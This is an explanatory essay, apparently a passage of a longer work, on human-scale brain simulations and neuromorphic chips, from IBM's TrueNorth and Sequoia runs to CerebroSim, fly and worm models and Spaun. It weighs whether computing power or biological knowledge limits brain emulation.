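The researchers based the wiring on a database of connections in the macaque monkey's brain. They reduced 383 brain regions to 77 and used a brain atlas to set the relative size of each. For 13 regions without a recorded volume, they used the median size of similar regions. The database showed which regions were connected, but not how individual neurons were connected. The researchers spread the long connections as widely as possible to put the greatest load on the computer's communication system. This was a sensible way to test the simulator, but they were not trying to reproduce a monkey's brain.

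Wong and his colleagues wrote that they had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain". Modha (2012) repeated the statement in his post *10¹⁴*. He said that DARPA's target of 10¹⁴ synapses was probably inspired by two textbook estimates for the human brain, 0.6 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁴. The Sequoia run had about as many synapses as the brain but resembled it in few other ways.

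The number of neurons doesn't match the brain's either. Preissl and colleagues put the number of synapses per neuron at 256 in TrueNorth and about 10,000 in the brain. To reach 10¹⁴ synapses, the Sequoia network therefore needed about five times as many neurons as a human brain. At 10,000 per neuron, the same number of synapses would have been enough for only 14 billion neurons. The first run had the same mismatch, with three times as many neurons as the human cortex but only 8% as many synapses. That run could be described as "human scale" or "far below human scale", depending on whether the writer counted neurons or synapses.

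Both runs measured simulation speed, and the network performed no task in either. In other work, IBM's researchers used Compass for tasks such as recognising characters and steering robots.

### The argument over the cat

Modha's group had already been in a public dispute over the word "scale". In November 2009, the group announced a simulation with 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses, run on 147,456 processors using the earlier simulator, C2. Berkeley Lab headlined its announcement *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*.

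Days later, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. According to Scientific American, he accused Modha of "mass deception" and called the paper a "hoax" and a "scam". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his scientific objection that the simulation used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels. He said that it left out 99.999% of the brain. According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), he thought the simulation didn't even reach the level of an ant.

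Markram had a competing project. His Blue Brain group in Switzerland was simulating a slice of rat brain in much more biological detail, and he had said that year that building a human brain within ten years was possible. Modha had not claimed to have a working cat brain. Before the announcement, he said the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying it was only cat-*scale*. The Gordon Bell prize rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and by that standard the simulation was a success.

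Markram was right that matching the size of a cat's cortex doesn't reproduce one. His figure of 99.999% is less convincing, because nobody knew how many of the missing details affect what a brain can do. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum, said the field had no theory of which element was basic. It might be the neuron, or something smaller such as the ion channel. Adding detail would have settled the matter only if the simulation also behaved like the animal. In 2009, nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water.

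The objection applies at least as much to the 2012 runs, which had far more neurons but cut each synapse down to one bit.

### Does "1,542 times too slow" mean that hardware was the limit?

The 1,542-fold slowdown in the Sequoia run reflects the inefficiency of simulating one machine on another, so it doesn't show that computers needed to become 1,542 times faster to match a brain. Sequoia's processors had to carry out a long series of instructions to do what a TrueNorth core does directly in its circuits. For the same reason, the simulator of the 6502 processor was too slow to play video games that the chip itself could run.

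By a rough count, Sequoia probably had enough arithmetic speed. If its simulated neurons fired 8.1 times a second, as in the first run, and every point in the grids was a working synapse, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ spikes would cross synapses in each simulated second. Updating 530 billion neurons a thousand times, at an assumed 10 operations per update, adds 5.3 × 10¹⁵, for a total of about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Sequoia probably sustained 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or more on programs that suited it, so it should have finished in about half a second, but it took 1,542 seconds. These operations are not the same as FLOP, but the gap is so large that most of the time must have gone on other work, such as reading memory, sorting spikes and exchanging messages.

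Adding more processors would not have closed the gap. In one test, Preissl and colleagues simulated the same 32 million cores on different amounts of hardware. The simulation took 324 seconds on one rack, 47 on eight, and 37 on 16. Sixteen times the hardware gave less than nine times the speed, and the last doubling cut the time by only about a fifth. The phases that depend on communication limited the speedup.

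Better software did speed up the simulations. On an older Blue Gene/P, the researchers changed how processors exchanged spikes, so that one processor could write them directly into another's memory without the two first agreeing on how many messages to expect. Four racks could then simulate 81,000 cores in real time, while the old method took 2.1 times as long on the same hardware. A simulation's slowdown therefore depends partly on how well the simulator is written.

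Those 81,000 cores would fit on about 20 TrueNorth chips.

Compass and TrueNorth produce the same spikes when they run the same network, so chips running the Sequoia network would have produced the same half-second of activity sooner. Running that network 1,542 times faster would not have enabled it to read or reason.

Speed does matter for research. If a simulated day takes four years, researchers can't practically let a network learn from a day's experience, and they can test very few designs. That supports Moravec's argument that powerful machines help people find methods by letting them try more. But here speed limits the search for the right network, and the 2012 runs provide no evidence about how long that search would take.

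### Twelve gigawatts or half a megawatt?

Modha wrote in 2014 that a hypothetical computer fast enough to run the Sequoia simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, whereas the brain uses 20 watts. Twelve gigawatts is about what a dozen large nuclear reactors produce. The comparison makes the brain look 600 million times more efficient than a computer.

Modha's figure of 12 GW implies that Sequoia used about 7.8 MW (12 GW divided by 1,542), or 79 watts for each of its 98,304 processor chips and their memory, which is plausible. It also implies that a machine using 1,542 times as much power would run 1,542 times as fast. That is too generous, because speed rose more slowly than the number of racks in the tests with 32 million cores. A Blue Gene/Q might not have reached real time at any size.

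TrueNorth chips need far less. Merolla, Arthur and colleagues (2014), in *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, describe a chip with 4,096 cores, a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It used 63 milliwatts while processing video of 400 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second. Modha gives 70 milliwatts. The Sequoia network would take:

2.084 × 10⁹ cores ÷ 4,096 cores per chip ≈ 509,000 chips

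509,000 chips × 0.07 watts ≈ 36,000 watts

This is about 340,000 times less than 12 GW, for what would be the same network at the same speed.

The 36 kilowatts cover only the chips. A working machine also needs power supplies, circuit boards, and links that carry spikes between chips. Modha's plan for a rack of 4,096 chips allowed about 4 kilowatts. That is nearly 1 watt per chip, or 14 times what the chip alone uses. At that rate, the Sequoia network would fill 124 racks and use about 500 kilowatts, which is still only 1/24,000 of 12 GW but 25,000 times what a brain uses.

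Even 500 kilowatts may be too low. A chip uses more power when its neurons fire more often, and the widely spread connections in the Sequoia network would send many spikes between chips and racks. Nobody has tested TrueNorth near this size. The largest system shown by Modha (2019) had 64 chips, about one eight-thousandth of the number required.

Most of the 12 GW was therefore needed only because the machine was poorly suited to this particular network. IBM's engineers greatly reduced the power needed by changing the machine's design. Merolla and colleagues suggested using the chip to detect and classify objects, which is useful but far from human ability. If slow, power-hungry hardware had been the only obstacle to human ability in such networks, much better hardware should have brought them noticeably closer. This is only modest evidence that there were other obstacles, because nobody built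 a TrueNorth machine of human scale and the chips couldn't learn. Neural Loop's *TrueNorth*, a hardware guide, now lists the chip as "End Of Life".

### Larger neuromorphic machines

Other groups have since built much larger neuromorphic systems. Intel's Hala Point contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. In China, Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong, has 960 Darwin-III chips in 15 servers. The university says the system has nearly as many neurons as a macaque brain and typically uses 2,000 watts.

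| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One TrueNorth chip | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.07 watts |
| Planned TrueNorth rack | 4 billion | 1 trillion | About 250 | About 4,000 watts |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | About 110 | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | About 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | About 100 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 watts |

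The comparison with a macaque is based on the number of neurons, like the earlier comparisons with cats and humans. Darwin Monkey has only about 50 synapses per neuron. Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 1,000 Darwin Monkeys or 780 Hala Points, and either would need about 2 megawatts, not counting the links between machines. The newer machines do worse than TrueNorth by this measure partly because they can do more. Loihi 2 has 8-bit synapses and lets users program how its neurons behave, and Darwin-III can learn while it runs.

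Power figures for single chips are as misleading for Hala Point as they were for TrueNorth. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) estimates Hala Point's power by multiplying the worst case for one Loihi 2 chip, 1 watt, by the number of chips. The result, 1,152 watts, is less than half of Intel's maximum for the whole system. Hala Point's more than 2,300 ordinary processors probably account for part of the difference.

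Darwin Monkey's developers called it the first brain-like computer to combine "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing, language and learning, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Its neuron count and power consumption are not evidence for that claim. Supporting it would require results on tasks that other systems have also tried.

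Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, who received Hala Point from Intel, were more careful. In *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, they reported that neuromorphic computing had already beaten conventional computing on speed, accuracy and energy at a smaller scale, and they hoped Hala Point would show whether this continues at a larger one.

Most of the tasks in papers published in 2026 are small and specialised. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) uses a single chip to represent images as combinations of a few simple patterns. *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) uses Loihi 2 to work out an object's position and orientation. Its method benefits from the chip's energy efficiency but doesn't use the spike-based, asynchronous messages that make the chip resemble a brain. SpiNNaker2,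 a chip made of many small processors, has run a language-modelling benchmark on only 390 milliwatts, but this doesn't show that the chip could run a large modern language model.

IBM moved furthest from imitating the brain with NorthPole, a chip that Modha's group introduced in 2023. Like TrueNorth, it places memory beside the computing circuits, but it runs ordinary artificial neural networks. Modha told the journal *PNAS* that his group was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture. The group had reported that NorthPole classified images five times faster than a conventional system, using a tiny fraction of the energy.

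DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues connected 288 NorthPole cards in a rack that uses 30 kilowatts (*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, 2025). The rack runs three copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for 28 simultaneous users. Each user receives a new token (a piece of a word) every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second. If the 28 users share the three copies, the rack uses about 3 joules per token. If each copy serves 28 users, it uses about 1 joule. People could use this service today, and it is the clearest success of the TrueNorth line in language, although it does not depend on spikes.

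### Why frontier AI still runs on graphics chips

The companies building the most capable AI systems mainly use graphics chips (GPUs) and other chips made for the same kind of arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips have not replaced them, though they can be far more energy-efficient on suitable tasks.

One reason is that modern language models are poorly suited to spiking chips. TrueNorth saves energy because most of its neurons are inactive at any moment and inactive neurons need little computation. A language model mostly does the dense arithmetic that suits GPUs, so skipping inactive units saves much less energy.

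Hala Point also has limited memory capacity. Its 128 billion 8-bit synapses could store at most 128 billion parameters across 1,152 chips. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a single Nvidia B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for 192 billion parameters of that size if it stored nothing else. The GPU uses up to 1,000 watts in its standard form, less than half of Hala Point's maximum.

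In return, Hala Point can read its memory 2,000 times faster than the B200, at 16 petabytes a second compared with 8 terabytes. That speed is valuable when a model writes text for one person, because the computer has to reread the parameters for every token, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. It matters less in training, or when many people use the same model at once, because the GPU can then reuse each parameter it reads. NorthPole involves the same trade-off. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up NorthPole's entire 288-card system but fits in the memory of a single AMD MI300X GPU.

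Software also favours GPUs. AI developers have spent years building programs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and even a very similar chip from another company has trouble competing. AMD advertised 1,307 trillion operations a second for the MI300X, but it reached only about 620 trillion in an independent test, which made it slower than an Nvidia chip with a lower official rating. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes this to AMD's less mature software. Programming a neuromorphic chip is a much bigger change for developers. Modha compared translating an ordinary program for TrueNorth to using a hammer on a screw, and IBM had to create a new programming language and teaching material for it.

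NorthPole and TrueNorth also run networks trained on other machines. A company creating a new frontier model therefore still needs a large GPU cluster or something similar, which it can also use to run the model.

These obstacles partly reinforce each other. Researchers developed methods that use dense arithmetic because GPUs were available and fast at it, and chip makers then improved their chips for those methods. No one has yet found a way to train sparse, spiking networks that perform as well as today's language models. Someone still might, and neuromorphic chips would then have a large advantage.

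Meanwhile, companies are adopting the part of the design that helps existing models. Chips from Groq and Cerebras store a model's parameters in fast on-chip memory but don't imitate neurons. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reported at about $20 billion. A month later, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras, mainly to give users faster answers from models that write at length while reasoning.

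## What have later simulations of human, worm and fly brains shown?

In September 2026, researchers in China described a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, but nobody has yet emulated a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. Human-scale runs need memory and fast communication, while emulating a worm depends on how well researchers understand worms.

### From the K computer to the Digital Brain

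In 2013, a team from Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the team connected the neurons at random and was only testing the computer and NEST, an open-source program that simulates networks of spiking neurons.

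The network was much smaller than the one IBM simulated on Sequoia in 2012, but its synapses were more elaborate. Each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that push their targets towards firing) had 24 bytes of memory, compared with one bit in TrueNorth. The extra memory allowed the synapses to change.

Markus Diesmann, who led the team, thought that if a machine with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could represent 1% of the brain's network, one with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could represent all of it, and he hoped this would happen within ten years. He was roughly right about the date but overestimated the computing power needed. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs with a combined peak of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The journal version of this work, known as the Digital Brain, appeared in 2024.

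The Digital Brain simulates integrate-and-fire neurons in steps of one millisecond. It ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. The running time less than doubled even though the number of spikes more than quadrupled, presumably because much of that time is spent updating the neurons whether or not they fire.

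Some of the improvement since 2013 came from better software and from networks better suited to the machine. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists two runs on the K computer. The earlier one, slightly larger than the run RIKEN announced, took 2,481 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a network with 11.1 trillion synapses. A later run, by Jun Igarashi and colleagues, had 24.5 trillion synapses and took 322 seconds, using 23% fewer nodes (the separate computers within the machine). Per node, it simulated about 22 times as many synapses in the same time. The software accounts for only part of this gain, because Igarashi's network connected neurons according to distance, and short connections are easier to keep on one node.

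The K computer also ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, 416 times slower than real time. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but they have very few synapses each, so the run was less demanding than its neuron count suggests.

In the Digital Brain, memory and communication were the bottleneck. Even in the fastest part of the calculation, each GPU reached only 0.15 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 2% of its peak of about 9 × 10¹². Spikes are sparse, so the data for each one are scattered through memory, and the GPU can't fetch them in the long continuous blocks it handles best. Each GPU's memory capacity also limited the number of neurons.

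### Fitting the model to one man's brain scans

Lu and colleagues based the Digital Brain's anatomy on brain scans of their corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. They divided the scanned brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, called voxels, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability of a connection between any two voxels from another kind of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. The program then chose individual connections at random according to those probabilities.

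Neurons in the simulated cortex have an average of 1,000 incoming synapses, and those in the cerebellum have 100. By those averages, the model should have about 24 trillion synapses, half the number reported. The researchers may have counted a connection twice when it acts through two types of receptor.

The researchers set the synapse strengths using functional MRI, which tracks neural activity slowly and indirectly by measuring blood oxygen. The full model has nearly 50 trillion parameters, far too many to fit one by one, so they assumed that synapse strengths follow a common distribution for neurons of the same type in the same voxel. They fitted these distributions with a smaller model of 200 million neurons, then drew strengths from them for the full model of 86 billion.

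With the subject at rest, the simulated scan signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real one. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model was fitted to that same signal.

In a second experiment, which was a better test, one of the researchers looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was, 30 times in all. The team worked out what input would make activity in the model's primary visual area match activity in his, fed that input to the area, and left everything else in the model as it had been fitted to resting brain activity. The simulated activity spread, and its correlation with his real brain activity averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. The researchers could also predict his ratings from the simulated activity with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

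So the model's connections carry some information about how activity spreads through a person's brain. But the model's input came from the brain of someone who had already seen the picture, not from the picture itself. A separate formula, trained on the real brain's activity, then turned the model's output into a rating.

Size contributed little to these results. Lu and colleagues found that the scan signals stayed highly consistent when they enlarged the fitted network, even though the full model has 430 times as many neurons. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Diesmann argues that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones", but none of these large runs has yet shown an ability that a smaller version lacked. He could still be right, because a scan signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and might hide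 such differences.

### CerebroSim

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) doubled the number of synapses. It simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500. The simulation had about 1,160 synapses per neuron, near the bottom of the range for the human brain.

The main difficulty was delivering the spikes. The program runs as nearly 300,000 processes, each with a share of the neurons, and a process may have to send spikes to about 19,000 others. The average message is 357 bytes. Network links usually approach full speed with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

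CerebroSim deals with this in two ways. It sends messages in several hops and, at each stop, bundles those with the same next destination. It also takes advantage of the delays in real nerve fibres. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to arrive, so the program can send it in the background while the processors do other work. Together these changes made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as one using standard communication routines.

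When a spike arrives, the processor has to look up the synapses of the neuron that sent it and change the inputs of their targets. These targets are scattered through memory, and updating each one takes very little arithmetic. Feng and colleagues keep the synapse data in the fastest memory and fetch the next entry before the processor needs it. They also assign each target neuron to one thread (a strand of the program that runs alongside others), so two threads never change the same neuron at once. Memory still limits how fast the processor can deliver spikes.

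The run sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each node has a peak of about 120.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so:

18,432 nodes × 120.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2.22 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.1%

That is close to LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on sparse equations, which supports the view that HPCG is a better guide to brain simulation than the standard TOP500 benchmark. CerebroSim overlaps most of its communication with computation, so slow access to memory is probably the main reason for the low percentage of peak. The peak also includes circuits for multiplying matrices, which a simulation of integrate-and-fire neurons can hardly use.

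A computer with the same memory and network but far fewer arithmetic units might therefore have run CerebroSim nearly as fast. LineShine had about 90 times more computing power, measured in FLOP/s, than the simulation used. The simulation was limited by how LineShine's memory was arranged, which is a matter of machine design.

Better software can still make brain simulations much faster on existing machines. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, simulated several areas of a marmoset's brain more than 22 times faster than the NEST simulator by making processors wait for each other less often. When a spike arrives late, their program goes back and recalculates only the neurons that the spike affects.

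Feng and colleagues report that CerebroSim's computing took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but they don't give a slowdown factor or say how much brain time this covered. The simulation ran about 2,900 times slower than real time if it covered one second, or about 290 times slower if it covered ten. It is therefore unclear whether CerebroSim is faster or slower than the Digital Brain.

### Synapses that a random-number generator can replace

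CerebroSim's synapses never change. The program draws their strengths and delays from normal distributions (bell curves) and assigns their targets at random within limits set by brain scans.

This lets the simulation run without storing the synapses. A computer's random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. When a neuron fires, the program can calculate a seed from details such as the neuron's number, use it to regenerate the neuron's synapses with the same targets, strengths and delays, and then discard them. In a test on 144 nodes, covering less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. Feng and colleagues do not say whether the full run used this method.

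Synapses that a generator can recreate hold nothing that the network has learned. A trained language model is different, because replacing all of its parameters with random numbers from the same distribution would leave the file the same size but make the model produce gibberish.

The brain scans add only a little real structure. They constrain which parts of the brain connect, but within those constraints the model connects individual neurons at random. The model has 19,968 voxels, so a table with one number for every pair has about 400 million entries. With 100 trillion synapses, each entry represents 250,000 synapses on average.

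Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain, and adding computers would not have provided that knowledge.

The simulated brain performs no task. The researchers show spike patterns from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, under a "normal" and an "epilepsy" setting. In the epilepsy setting, the excitatory neurons fire more irregularly and in clusters. The researchers hope such models will help people study brain disorders and test treatments. But they don't compare the patterns with recordings from patients, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

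Another human-scale simulation may follow in Germany. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the JUPITER supercomputer could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. Tangermann says the team has already demonstrated this, but the paper's largest simulations used 1,024 GPUs on a different machine. For larger networks, the researchers had a few processors build their share of the network, without simulating any activity, and measured the time and memory this took. Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, said "we can't make simulations of the brain" even with simulations the size of one.

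### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

Adding detail can also make a model more demanding. In 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo simulated a mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections.

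The simulation models each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, each with its own electrical state, so it can represent activity inside dendrites, which the Digital Brain and CerebroSim leave out. Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds, whereas such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Simulating each neuron took a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for this work. If that applies to the 32-second run, each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each of the 9 million neurons. That is close to the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s used by the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron.

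If each neuron required the same amount of computation, simulating a human brain with 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A machine that sustained CerebroSim's speed would take about 25 hours to simulate one second. This estimate is based on only one program and one level of detail, but it shows that computing power is sufficient for a human-scale simulation only if the simulated neurons can be simple.

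| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown factor | Neuron model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | About 2,400 | Points without branches |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Integrate-and-fire |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Up to 32 | Hundreds of compartments |
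| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported | Integrate-and-fire |

Arkhipov thinks a very detailed simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. If the computation per neuron stayed the same, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours. He also stressed that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The mouse model has no learning, no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave) and only rough input from the senses. He said the team needs much more data on all of these than anyone has.

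### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is an easier test because computing power is ample. If each of its 302 neurons took as much computation as one in the mouse simulation, simulating them all would need about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the peak speed of a $10,000 graphics chip from 2020.

OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project that Stephen Larson helped to start in 2011, has been trying to build a complete digital worm. Its software can make a soft simulated body crawl and swim if the muscles receive suitable signals. Simulating a nervous system that produces those signals is harder. The connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, and often not whether a signal excites or inhibits the cell that receives it.

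*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) describes a more recent model, BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed simulation of the worm's circuit for sensing and movement to a body in simulated surroundings. The worm's movements change what it senses, which changes how it moves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who published BAAIWorm in 2024, modelled 136 neurons and adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings from living worms. The simulated worm then zigzagged towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

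That is a real advance on 2020, but it covers fewer than half of the neurons and one kind of behaviour. Living worms also lay eggs, learn to avoid harmful bacteria, and search for food differently when they are hungry. The fitted strengths may also differ from the actual ones. In the crab circuit that Prinz and colleagues studied, very different parameters produced almost the same rhythm, so a model can reproduce one behaviour with parameters that would fail to produce another.

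Measurements from living worms suggest that better wiring diagrams would not be enough. In 2023, Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because the neurons also release signalling molecules that travel outside synapses. Carlsmith expected signals of this kind to add little computation. He may well be right, but researchers have to find out what the signals do before they can simulate them.

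### The fruit fly

In 2024, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated how a fruit fly's brain responds to sugar. They used FlyWire, a map of a fly's brain completed that year, to build a model with about 10⁵ integrate-and-fire neurons and 5 × 10⁷ synapses. CerebroSim has two million times as many synapses.

Shiu and his colleagues set the strength of each connection according to the number of synapses between the two neurons, rather than fitting each one separately. They used the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases to decide whether the connection excites or inhibits. Otherwise, all the neurons follow the same rules.

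When the researchers activated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that a real fly uses to extend its mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger this response, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions. When the team activated neurons that detect touch on the antennae, the model identified the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. These results are better evidence than the Digital Brain's resting correlation, because the researchers tested the model against data they had not fitted it to.

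The fly brain model works best for short paths from a sense to a movement. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, while a living brain is always active. It leaves out electrical synapses, hunger and learning, so it can't reproduce behaviour that depends on the fly's internal state or past experience.

It also has no body. FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which generates the rhythm of its steps. Other groups have built simulated fly bodies. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained artificial neural networks to make one walk and fly like real flies recorded on video, which reproduces the movements without copying the nervous system. NeuroMechFly, another simulated body, can follow a second fly using a visual network based partly on the connectome.

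In 2026, the company Eon Systems combined Shiu's brain model with the NeuroMechFly body. The simulated fly walked, groomed and fed. The brain model helped select these actions, but ready-made software controllers handled the leg movements. Someone watching only the animation can't tell which parts of the behavior come from the connectome.

### Spaun, a brain model with designed abilities

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo presented in 2012, has about 2.5 million neurons, far fewer than the large simulations. It can still do eight tasks, including copying a digit, remembering a list, counting, answering questions about a list, and completing simple patterns like those in intelligence tests. It receives images of digits and symbols as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

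Spaun can do these things because its designers decided what each group of neurons should compute. One group might hold a list in memory while another compares two items. A mathematical method then finds connection strengths that make the spiking neurons approximate these computations. The broad layout follows the brain's anatomy, but the detailed wiring comes from the design, not from a connectome.

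On the computers of 2012, Spaun took hours to simulate one second, which made it slower than any of the large simulations with a reported slowdown factor. Unlike them, it could perform tasks a psychologist would recognise. Faster computers would have let it answer sooner, but each new ability needed more design. Spaun is the clearest sign in this field that abilities come from how a network is organised, and that large numbers of neurons and high speed do not provide that organisation.

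It's also narrow. A system whose designers have to specify each ability by hand may never acquire enough of them to match a person.

### Is knowledge the limit on emulation?

The most plausible obstacles to emulating small animals' brains are unknown connection strengths, unknown cell properties and unknown signals outside synapses, while a lack of computing power is clearly not an obstacle.

The fly gives more direct evidence. Computers could have run 10⁵ integrate-and-fire neurons, an old type of model, long before 2024. Soon after the map of the fly's brain became available, a simple model based on it made correct predictions about feeding and grooming, as one would expect if the lack of a map had been the main constraint. Synapse counts and a few general rules were enough for some circuits, which suggests that researchers don't need every parameter for every purpose.

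The worm simulation may remain unfinished partly because relatively few people have worked on it. OpenWorm has never had anything like the budget of a large AI company, and a well-funded effort to measure the worm's neurons might have finished years ago. But the money would have gone mostly on microscopes and experiments, so the simulation was still held back by a lack of knowledge.

Computing power can also help to produce the missing knowledge. Bossard and colleagues point out that detailed models need too much computing power to run repeatedly with different parameters. In one of their examples, simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of half a human cortex takes about 200 core-hours (one processor core working for 200 hours), so testing 10,000 sets of parameters would take 2 million core-hours. They therefore recommend simpler models of whole populations of neurons for many questions.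 They also warn that a model can match brain signals without reproducing what causes them, and more computing power does not remove that problem.

Mapping a brain also takes computation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. The project could take 17 years. The essay's newer estimate is about five years and $100 million, partly because PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, checks the tracing automatically. Two other reasons are a polymer that swells brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that the connections are visible under light microscopes, and proteins that give each neuron its own colour.

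At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would take roughly $120 billion. As with the worm, the map would show the connections but not everything about how they work.

Some researchers hope to get around this by training a model on recordings of brain activity. A new project at Stanford aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that scientists will collect over the next five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports continuing doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful. Training the model will take computing power, but scientists have to collect the data first.

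Computing power could become the limit later. If an accurate human brain needs neurons as detailed as those in the mouse simulation, existing supercomputers are tens of thousands of times too slow to run it in real time. If integrate-and-fire neurons are good enough, the gap is small. Nobody knows which is true, so estimating the computing power needed for emulation also depends on knowledge that biologists don't yet have.

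### When might whole-brain simulation arrive?

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields* (2025), Jun Igarashi, who led the faster of the two runs on the K computer, considered trends in supercomputers and in methods for sorting neurons into types, mapping their connections and recording their activity. He expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, one of a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044, and one of a human brain probably later than that.

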